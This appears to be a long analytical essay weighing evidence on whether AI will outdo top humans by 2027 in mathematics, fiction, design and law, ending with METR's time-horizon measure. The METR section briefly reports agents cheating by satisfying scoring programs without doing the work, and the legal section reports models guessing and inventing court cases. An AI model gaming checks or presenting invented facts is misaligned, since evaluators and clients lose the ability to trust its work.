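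The growth is more informative than the level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. That would fit Musk's timetable well. But the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over to Claude, and if the rest depends on choosing good questions, progress could slow well before full automation.

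### Experiments and data

Judges can compare AI with biologists and chemists on most of their work outside the lab, from forming hypotheses to writing up results. Such comparisons still seem rare. The closest from 2026 is probably Microsoft's diagnosis study, which tested doctors rather than researchers. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked virologists difficult troubleshooting questions about laboratory work in their own specialities. The virologists averaged 22% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of them. Although o3 is now well out of date, it clearly beat the typical expert. But a few of the virologists still did better, and answering troubleshooting questions is a small part of virology.

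The most careful experiment on hypotheses comes from research on language models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas and rate them without knowing which ones came from AI. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ideas, which scored higher on many measures. These experiments used old models, but they are a good reason to distrust any comparison of untested hypotheses.

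The laboratory sciences differ from mathematics most in how ideas are tested. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of being right each time it attacks a problem. In mathematics it can make 500 attempts and use Lean to reject the failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. If each attempt needs three months in a laboratory, there may be time and money for only ten, and the chance falls to about 10%. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist who writes as Neuroskeptic (2026) rightly distinguishes his own "empirical world of evidence, experiments, and data" from the realm of proofs.

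### From famous proofs to everything else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the Riemann proof has very wide implications. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he points out that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, whereas until November one could suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yates also thinks AI has now overtaken people in what is arguably their hardest kind of thinking.

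The main objection, contained in Yudkowsky's own phrase, is that proofs are exceptionally easy to test. A company can have a model attempt a huge number of problems, let a program check every answer, and train the model on the correct ones. No program can judge a choice of research question or whether an explanation is clear to a reader. This fits METR's results, in which Claude models did very well when someone had defined success for them and less well when they had to define it themselves.

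However, ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because mathematicians could check proofs too and none of them found this one. Lean gives little help in deciding what to prove next, since it can only confirm a step after someone has written it. To complete an argument that long, Claude and Alpöge had to keep choosing sensible intermediate goals, which takes something very like a researcher's judgement. Alpöge says that he chose the overall direction but that Claude made many of the later choices.

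So there is strong evidence that AI can now find proofs that the best mathematicians can't, at least with an expert's guidance. This doesn't show that AI is better at research as a whole. A fifty-page account of the Riemann proof that number theorists could teach from would be better evidence of that than a proof of another Millennium problem, especially if Claude wrote the account without Alpöge's help.

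## How can AI be compared with people at writing and design?

Nearly all writing and design work is digital, so Musk's forecast covers it. No program can verify that a novel, a poster or the layout of a banking app is good the way the proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof. People have to judge the work, and competent judges often disagree.

AI has beaten promising young writers at short passages of fiction, even when other writers were the judges. It still seems to be behind on whole books. The best-known design tests don't include human designers.

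A blind comparison shows which of two works people prefer when they don't know who made them. Readers usually see only a page or two, though, so the result doesn't show whether they would want to read a whole book. Expert panels can read longer works and give reasons, but they are small, and their members may follow the same fashions. Sales show what people will pay for, but they also depend on price, advertising and whether the author already has fans. A prize shows that a work impressed good judges once, but the public rarely learns how many similar works lost.

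### Passages of up to 450 words

The most careful blind study is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In it, 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions: twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the style and an outline of the passage. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI one. No writer judged their own work.

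For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works except the passage it would have to imitate. The table gives the share of comparisons that AI won.

| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
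| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If AI wins a share p of comparisons, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the human's are (1 − p)/p, so the ratio of the two is (p/(1 − p))². The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means that AI won 74% of the time, not the 89% that a reader might expect. (The first column of the table comes from converting the published ratios in this way.)

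The 58% figure is the most relevant to Musk's forecast because it concerns quality and the judges were experts. Its confidence interval runs from 52% to 63%. It corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo points, slightly less than Deep Blue's over Kasparov. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives 62% for the same contest because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair.

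AI had some advantages in this contest. The writers were imitating someone else, while good authors normally write in their own voice. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the instructions contained, although some of the writers had no doubt read the authors' books. Because of the outline, neither side had to invent a story, which is a large part of a novelist's job. The fine-tuned models also produced only 30 passages in total, each of which was compared with three human ones.

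GPT-4o is very old by December 2026 standards, and newer models may well write better. But companies have mostly trained them to write code and solve problems, so progress could be slower in fiction than in mathematics.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't compare the AI's writing with the famous authors' own passages, because readers might have recognized them or found them online. Chakrabarty later tried this comparison with some creative-writing students. According to Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, the students preferred AI imitations of Junot Díaz, Sigrid Nunez and Tony Tulathimutte to the authors' real prose, or couldn't tell which was which. A large trial of that kind would be much better evidence for the strict reading than a contest against student writers, though the AI would still be imitating styles that writers such as Díaz had to invent.

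### Quizzes for general readers

Ordinary readers slightly preferred AI writing in several less formal tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But Claude had chosen the human passages that it then rewrote, and the blogger mleddy (2026) complained in *AI or Humans?* that some of these human passages weren't especially good. The large number of readers leaves almost no doubt about which of the quiz's ten passages people like, but five pairs are far too few to compare AI with human authors in general.

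The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) tested readers with eight stories of about 350 words, each about a demon. The human authors were experienced and widely read, but they wrote their stories fairly quickly. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably tell which stories were by AI, and they preferred the AI ones. In Italy, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT and one by Alberto Moravia, one of the country's best-known novelists. It found only modest differences, but a single story is a limited test of Moravia's writing.

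The journalist Max Read was not surprised by any of this. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, he regards it as well established that non-experts are bad at spotting AI text and prefer it "consistently if modestly".

### Why experts and general readers disagree

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked their judges to explain each choice. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. AI models produce clear, smooth prose by default, so it makes sense that general readers liked the AI passages even when the models hadn't been fine-tuned.

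General readers also disagreed with each other. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. When general readers judged the quality of passages from models given only instructions, kappa was 0.08. Two of them would have picked the same passage about 55% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

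Agreement among the trained writers, measured by kappa, was 0.41 on those passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. They mostly agreed on which passage in each fine-tuned pair was better, so AI's 58% win rate there didn't come from guessing. This suggests that the fine-tuned AI and the young writers overlapped in quality, with AI slightly ahead on average.

### Labels, and texts that give themselves away

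People judge a text differently if they think AI wrote it. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant a story by a person or by an AI, and told half of the participants that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Participants rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings.

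Other researchers have found the same penalty. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes a study in which people found identical text less authentic and less enjoyable when they believed that AI had helped to write it. Some authors have also lost book deals after accusations of using AI (Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?*, 2026).

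Removing the labels may not be enough if judges can still recognize AI text. Detection software identified 97% of the AI passages in the first part of Chakrabarty's experiment, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The trained writers may have noticed the same signs. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of the recurring habits of AI fiction, cites evidence that people who often write with ChatGPT are good at recognizing AI text. If some of the experts guessed correctly and marked passages down for that reason, part of AI's improvement after fine-tuning came from being harder to recognize. However, clichés were one of the signs, and they are a fair reason to mark a passage down, whoever wrote it.

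AI models can't yet replace people as judges, though they would be much cheaper. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored the same stories on 11 aspects of creativity without being told who wrote them. The model gave every AI story full marks for originality, and its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which an AI judge and a human reviewer agreed about which of two texts was better written in only 12 of 30 pairs.

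Author labels can reverse this bias. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, had 556 people and 13 AI models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. Both groups favoured whichever passage was labelled with a human author's name.

### The hundredth story

Comparing stories one pair at a time can't reveal whether an AI keeps writing the same story. Suppose a model ends every story with the heroine forgiving her father at a railway station. Each reader sees the ending once and may find it moving, so the model could win every comparison. But an editor who received a hundred of these stories would probably publish only one.

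There is a good deal of evidence that sameness is a real weakness of AI writing. *GENIE* (2026), which measures novelty in about 10,000 texts from 39 models, starts from earlier findings that long AI stories are uncreative or too much alike. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes some of this sameness to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and the range of its themes, emotions and styles narrows. AI prose is also more predictable than professionals' prose, as the title of *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) indicates. Fine-tuning a model on one author, such as Han Kang, would presumably help with style, but people who read many of the imitations might still want more variety.

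### Whole books, sales and prizes

A novel also has to keep its plot consistent and its characters interesting for 80,000 words or more. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought models couldn't yet do this automatically, and *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) still called long fiction difficult for AI. Blind comparisons of whole novels would take a lot of reading, so the best evidence comes from sales.

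Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books and matched them to their Amazon sales. Books in which a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales around launch. Books with no detectable AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. On average, a book in the first group therefore sold about half as many copies as one in the second.

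Some books flagged as AI-written did very well, and one sold 80,431 copies. Such books' share of sales also rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because there were more of them. But *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, an NBER paper by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel covering more than 333,000 e-books, found weaker sales and lower ratings for books that a detector flagged.

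These figures suggest that AI isn't ahead of self-published authors, let alone the best novelists. But they may understate what AI can do. Someone who publishes forty novels a year probably spends little effort on each, and a detector could class the best AI books as human-written if their makers had fine-tuned a model. A book with 30% AI text also counts as an AI book, so the figures include books written mostly by people.

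The bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage includes books of Pulitzer standard and screenplays of Oscar standard. Prizes are hard to use as tests, though, because organizers usually exclude AI, so nobody would enter an AI story openly. In May 2026, people online alleged that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The detection company Pangram reported in *ai is writing prize winning fiction* that its software had flagged the whole story. The prize's organizers then examined the winners' drafts, dated documents and notes, and were satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories, according to Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. Drafts are better evidence about a particular story than a detector's score. The story later won the overall prize from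 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*).

Even an undisputed win by an AI would be hard to interpret. If a tenth of the entries came from AI and were as good as the rest, an AI would win about one year in ten. An essay on the website of The Booker Prizes imagines an AI novel winning under a pseudonym, at which point "novelists would become obsolete". A single win would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show that AI could win again.

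### Factual writing

Judges of a news report or biography have to assess its accuracy as well as its style, but readers in a blind test usually can't tell whether it's accurate. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people couldn't reliably distinguish AI news articles from human ones. That result is weak evidence of quality, because a well-written article with an invented quotation would pass the same test. A fair comparison would give a journalist and an AI the same records and the same chance to phone witnesses. Fact-checkers would review both articles before readers chose between them, because readers could prefer the AI's style even if errors made its article unpublishable.

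### Design tests without designers

Researchers have built good methods for blind comparison of designs but have mostly used them to compare AI systems with each other. In *UI-Bench* (2025), experts saw two websites from different AI tools and chose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. In *TASTE* (2026), ten professional designers evaluated AI graphics. *FigmaEval* (2026) is more demanding because agents must turn a product's requirements into a set of editable screens in Figma, a program that interface designers use. Professional designers then compare the results without knowing which agent produced them.

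Some of these rankings use Elo ratings, which measure relative rather than absolute skill. The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every AI system's rating would not change the predicted results. A leaderboard can therefore compare AI with human designers only if it includes some human designs. The organizers could add them quite easily by paying good designers to work from the same instructions.

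Without such comparisons, there is only indirect evidence. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) examined AI-generated interface prototypes, and its title fairly summarizes the findings. That is enough for many clients, since a shop's checkout page, for example, should be conventional. A designer hired to make a company's brand stand out would need to produce more distinctive work.

Interfaces are easier to judge than posters in one respect, because researchers can watch people use them. If 500 people try to book a train ticket with each version, researchers can compare how long they take and how many mistakes they make, without relying on experts' taste. Video is harder to judge because it adds sound, timing and continuity between shots. A finished film is also more like a whole project than a single design, so Ajeya Cotra's forecasts about AI-made videos and games belong with the evidence on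 paid projects.

### Can taste have a superhuman level?

One could object that "superhuman" means nothing in the arts, because there may be no best story. Suppose that three judges rank three stories from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the panel has no favourite even though each judge is consistent.

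Another version of the objection is that the value of a work depends on who made it. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers, some reacted to learning that they had preferred AI passages by saying that the point of writing was the process and the intention rather than the quality of the prose. The objection is reasonable for some works. People who read a prison memoir, for example, care whether the author went to prison. Only the person who lived through the events can write such a book, so it shouldn't count against AI in judging Musk's forecast. Most novels, advertisements and logos don't depend on their maker in that way.

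The best reply to the first objection is that experts' preferences are already good enough to act on. Editors choose manuscripts and clients choose designers based on such judgments, and a kappa of 0.67 indicates agreement well above chance. Circular preferences are mainly a problem when the works are close in quality. If experts who didn't know the source kept preferring AI's stories to those of the best living authors, across many genres and panels, it would be strange to deny that AI had become better at writing stories.

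### A trial with 400 stories

Organizers could invite 100 leading authors to write four new stories each, of about 3,000 words, on broad themes such as a debt or a homecoming. An AI system would write a story on the same theme to pair with each of these 400, with no human editing. Fifty editors, critics and authors who weren't competing would each read 40 pairs, which would take about 16 hours and give every pair five judges. After choosing a winner in each pair, the judges would guess which story was by AI, so the organizers could check whether the AI lost mainly when judges recognized its work.

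If AI and people were equally good, AI would win the majority verdict in 221 or more of the 400 pairs only about 2% of the time, so 221 is a reasonable threshold. An AI with a true win rate of 58% would reach it almost 90% of the time. With 100 pairs, the equivalent threshold would be 61, and the same AI would usually miss it.

That would show that AI was better than leading authors on average, but under the strict reading it must beat the best of them. The ten authors with the best results could write ten more stories each for a second round, in which AI would again need 61 wins out of 100. To test whether the AI's stories are too alike, another panel would read twenty of them in a row and twenty by different authors, then choose which collection to publish.

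There isn't enough time to commission new novels before the end of 2027, but publishers have finished manuscripts that nobody outside the company has seen. Comparing 20 of these with AI novels on the same premises would make a small but useful test, and AI would need to win 15 of the comparisons. For design, the organizers could replace the stories with 400 briefs from real clients and ask the judges which design they would deliver. The organizers would first have to switch off the AI features in the human designers' software.

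## Can AI do legal work better than lawyers?

By the summer of 2025, AI products were outscoring practising lawyers on short research questions. The evidence on longer legal work is weaker, because companies that sell legal AI designed or ran the most recent tests. Legal work also has to be accurate, since a single invented court case can ruin a well-written brief (a written argument to a court).

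### Six kinds of legal work

Nearly all legal work can be done on a computer, but the law often reserves parts of it for people with a licence. The table outlines the rules in the United States, though the details vary by state.

| Task | Digital? | Who may do it for someone else? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Yes | Anyone, under a lawyer's supervision |
| Contract review | Yes | Anyone, under a lawyer's supervision |
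| Drafting | Yes | The same, but a lawyer must sign court papers |
| Advice on a particular case | Yes, by email or video | Lawyers, with some exceptions |
| Negotiation | Yes, unless the parties meet | Lawyers in legal disputes, anyone in many business deals |
| Advocacy | Yes in writing, but hearings only by video | Lawyers |

These restrictions don't measure ability. An American with no legal training may argue her own case, but a retired French judge without a US licence may not argue it for her, which doesn't show that the judge is unable to. Licensing also determines who is responsible for the work. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it whichever research tool she used. AI's lack of a law licence therefore doesn't count against Musk's forecast any more than its inability to sign off on engineering work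 does, but it makes evidence scarcer, since AI can't build up a record of cases won.

### Research questions

The best comparison of AI with practising lawyers is the *VLAIR* study of legal research by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Large US law firms helped write 200 questions like those their lawyers face every day. ChatGPT and three AI products designed for lawyers answered them in July 2025. Lawyers with research experience, supplied by a US firm, had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and clarity for 10%.

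The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mostly those that required context or judgement. They also wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their score because the graders used reference answers.

Vals AI also reports that AI did better on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. These margins don't fit the overall scores, which put AI ahead by between 5 and 9 points. Even if the lawyers did better on all the other 50 questions, AI's average lead would be (150 × 31 − 50 × 9)/200, or 21 points. The margins may have been calculated differently, but the overall scores look like the safer guide.

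The company has at least one of the four vendors as a customer, and it let vendors withdraw their products before publication, so weak products could have dropped out. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. But the study tested AI products from 17 months ago, and today's would probably win by more. The study's main limitation for judging Musk's forecast is that its human baseline was meant to represent the average lawyer, not an outstanding one.

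### Contracts and drafting

An earlier study by the same company, from February 2025, covered seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the legal AI company Harvey entered six of them. Its assistant beat the lawyers on four and tied with them at putting events in chronological order.

LawNext (2025) described a benchmark study in which AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers at drafting contracts, but the lawyers were clearly better when a task required commercial judgement. A lawyer may know, for example, that her client would accept a worse price to keep a supplier, and drafting skill can't replace that knowledge.

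Two Indian studies were less favourable to AI. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), AI performed about as well as a human expert on every task except legal research, though the expert's drafting showed a better grasp of context and strategy. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) had graders mark human and AI exam scripts blind. It excluded drafting because of strict layout rules, and the one AI draft a grader saw had so many formal defects that it was "not evaluable". The first study used models that are now very old, such as Claude 3 and LLaMA 2, and current models can surely follow a court's layout rules better.

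Direct comparisons in negotiation and oral advocacy seem to be very rare.

### Trials with law students

The main randomised trials used law students, not practising lawyers, and measured how much AI helped them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some students GPT-4 and graded everyone's work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

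A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had better results with newer tools. It involved 127 students (Werner, *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, 2025), who completed six tasks with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 38 to 140% on five of the tasks (AI World, *Legal AI past the productivity question*, 2026).

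Like METR's trials with programmers, these trials tested AI as an assistant, so they show little about how well it works on its own and even less about how it compares with lawyers who have twenty years' experience.

### Whole assignments

The newest evidence concerns agents that work through a client's files. In Harvey's benchmark, each task starts with a request like one Harvey says a partner would send to a junior lawyer, and an agent must meet every criterion to pass. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results from November on 120 private tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96% of the criteria but passed only 27% of the tasks.

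A model can meet 96.3% of criteria but pass only 27% of tasks because it must meet every criterion to pass. If it meets each criterion independently with probability 0.963, it has a 27% chance of meeting all of them when there are about 35. On the same assumption, a lawyer who met 97% of criteria would pass only 34% of such tasks. There was no lawyer baseline, so the model's scores don't show whether AI is better or worse than lawyers.

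There are other reasons for caution. Harvey, which wrote the test, sells legal AI. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models at most things, passed just 5% of the tasks and finished behind many weaker models, so the score may depend on something narrower than legal skill. The graders were two older AI models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI answers to a Polish legal exam and largely overlooked legal and logical faults that the human examiners had pointed out. Other results vary. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) lists one study where the correlation between AI and expert scores was as low as 0.26, and another, on Chinese legal tasks, where it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

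Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced lawyers judge its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer six hours on average. The product finished each task in under eight minutes, and the judges thought its answer was stronger than the expert-written one on nearly 40% of them. If the company's own figures are right, the expert's answer was at least as good on about 60%. The result is impressive for eight minutes' work, but it doesn't show that AI was better than the experts.

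### Invented cases

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact. In law, the notorious kind is a court case that doesn't exist. Language models write by predicting likely text, and case citations have a rigid form, with two names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can invent one that looks real. Tests have encouraged hallucination because most give marks for right answers and don't deduct any for wrong ones, which rewards a model for attempting every question, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explains.

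The first famous example came in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then briefly included the full text of that fake case, with links to the other fake cases it cited.

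Having a model search real sources first reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in research tools sold to lawyers. In the trial with 127 students, work done with Vincent AI had about the same hallucination rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new hallucinations.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes mainly to better models and tools.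 He doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem.

These counts include only errors that people filed and courts noticed. They depend on how many people file documents written with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often nobody checks, and how often a court spots the error and writes about it. If models made half as many errors but three times as many people filed their work unchecked, the count would rise by half. Someone who checks every citation never enters the database, even if her AI invents a case every day. Nobody knows how many invented cases judges have missed.

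The people involved in AI hallucination cases are often not lawyers. In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database doesn't identify the AI tool in four-fifths of the lawyers' entries. Matthew Lee, a barrister who collects British cases, had expected better technology to have solved most of the problem by now. His list reached 100 in October, with about 64% from people without a lawyer. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that some entries are only suspected or disputed.

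### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, is a better measure of the models themselves. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The name is misleading because it suggests the share of all answers that are false.

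The table shows the firm's figures from October and November 2026. The last two columns are illustrative, calculated as if each model answered 60% of questions correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 20 | 25% |
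| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

A model that declined every question would score zero, so a low rate isn't a sign of knowledge. At one point a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. The test also measures recall, whereas a model preparing a brief can look cases up. So GPT-6.2 Astra won't invent 59% of its citations, but a lawyer has more reason to worry about what it does when a search finds nothing.

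### A brief with 30 citations

Even rare errors add up. Suppose that each citation in a brief has a 99% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. A brief with 30 citations is then free of error with probability 0.99^30, or about 74%, so one in four contains at least one bad citation. For 99% of briefs to be clean, the AI could make only about one error in 3,000 citations. In practice errors probably cluster, which would leave more briefs clean and make the bad ones worse. (The bet between Marcus and Brundage includes writing briefs with no invented cases at all.)

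However, lawyers make mistakes too, such as misreading cases or citing ones that a higher court has overturned. If a good lawyer also gets one citation in a hundred wrong, her briefs are free of citation errors no more often than the AI's. A fair comparison needs a measured error rate for lawyers. It also has to account for how serious the errors are, since an invented case is usually worse than a wrong page number.

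Automatic checking can also remove many of the AI's errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. An agent could run it without human help before handing over the brief. But the tool can't check whether a real case supports the point it's cited for. If half of the AI's errors are invented cases and the tool catches all of those, each citation becomes 99.5% reliable and 86% of briefs are free of citation errors. To catch the remaining errors, a person or an AI has to read the cases.

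As invented cases become rarer, mistakes of judgement will matter more. Hicks reports on a Harvey study in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such mistakes could lose the client the case, and a citation checker wouldn't detect them.

### Beating good lawyers by the end of 2027

A convincing trial would use confidential files from closed matters, so that no model could have seen them. The organizers could choose 100 assignments each in research, contract review, drafting and advice, and give every one to an AI system and to a lawyer with at least ten years' experience in that field. Both would have the same databases, page limit and chance to question the client. The lawyers would work without AI, and nobody would edit the AI's work. Checkers would verify every citation, and three senior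 lawyers would then choose the better piece in each pair without knowing who wrote it.

AI should have to win at least 61 of the 100 comparisons in each category and make at most as many serious errors as the lawyers. If the AI wrote 3,000 citations in the drafting assignments and invented none, the organizers could be 95% confident that it invents fewer than about one in 1,000.

Negotiation needs a different design because nobody can negotiate the same dispute twice with a fresh mind. The organizers could randomly assign 200 experienced negotiators to face either a lawyer or an AI by email, then compare the settlements. For advocacy, retired judges could question both sides in writing and decide whose answers were more persuasive. These tests could finish within a few months, though a badly drafted contract may do no harm until the parties quarrel years later.

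If AI passed in all six kinds of work, it would be better than good lawyers on average, but the strict reading of Musk's forecast would still require it to beat the best specialists and their teams. It would count heavily against the forecast if the experienced lawyers won most of the comparisons in drafting or advice, even if AI won easily at research. It would also count heavily against the forecast if AI wrote the more persuasive briefs but kept inventing cases.

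## Can the length of tasks AI completes settle the question?

Most of the trials described so far compare AI with people once, in one field, so they can't show whether AI is improving fast enough to meet a deadline. A measure from METR, which also ran the trials that timed developers with and without AI, might show this. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially since 2019.

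By November 2026 the horizon had reportedly reached about one working week. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 13 weeks by the end of 2027. An AI that could do three months of programming would matter a great deal to employers, but the horizon wouldn't show whether it programmed better than the best people, and it would show even less about its ability in law or fiction.

### How METR measures a time horizon

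METR starts with a set of tasks (228 in early 2026). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score each attempt as a pass or fail.

People then do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used an expert's estimate.

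Next, an AI agent attempts every task several times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If t is the human time, h is the horizon and s is the slope, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · log₂(h/t)))

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log₂(h/t) is 0 and p is 50%. Each time the task gets half as long, the logarithm of the odds of success rises by s. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

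t = h / 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/s)

An agent's horizon depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. With a slope of 0.6, an agent might have a horizon of 40 hours at 50% success. For 80% success, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the agent manages tasks of about 8 hours. For 99% success it takes 7.7 halvings, which brings the length down to about 12 minutes.

The slope of 0.6 is illustrative but realistic. The curves METR has fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's results imply a slope of about 0.58 if all models share one slope, and about 0.41 if each model has its own. At a slope of 0.41, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete tasks of just under four hours 80% of the time and tasks of about one minute 99% of the time. The 99% figures here are calculated from the slopes, not measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short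 tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Three easy misreadings

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

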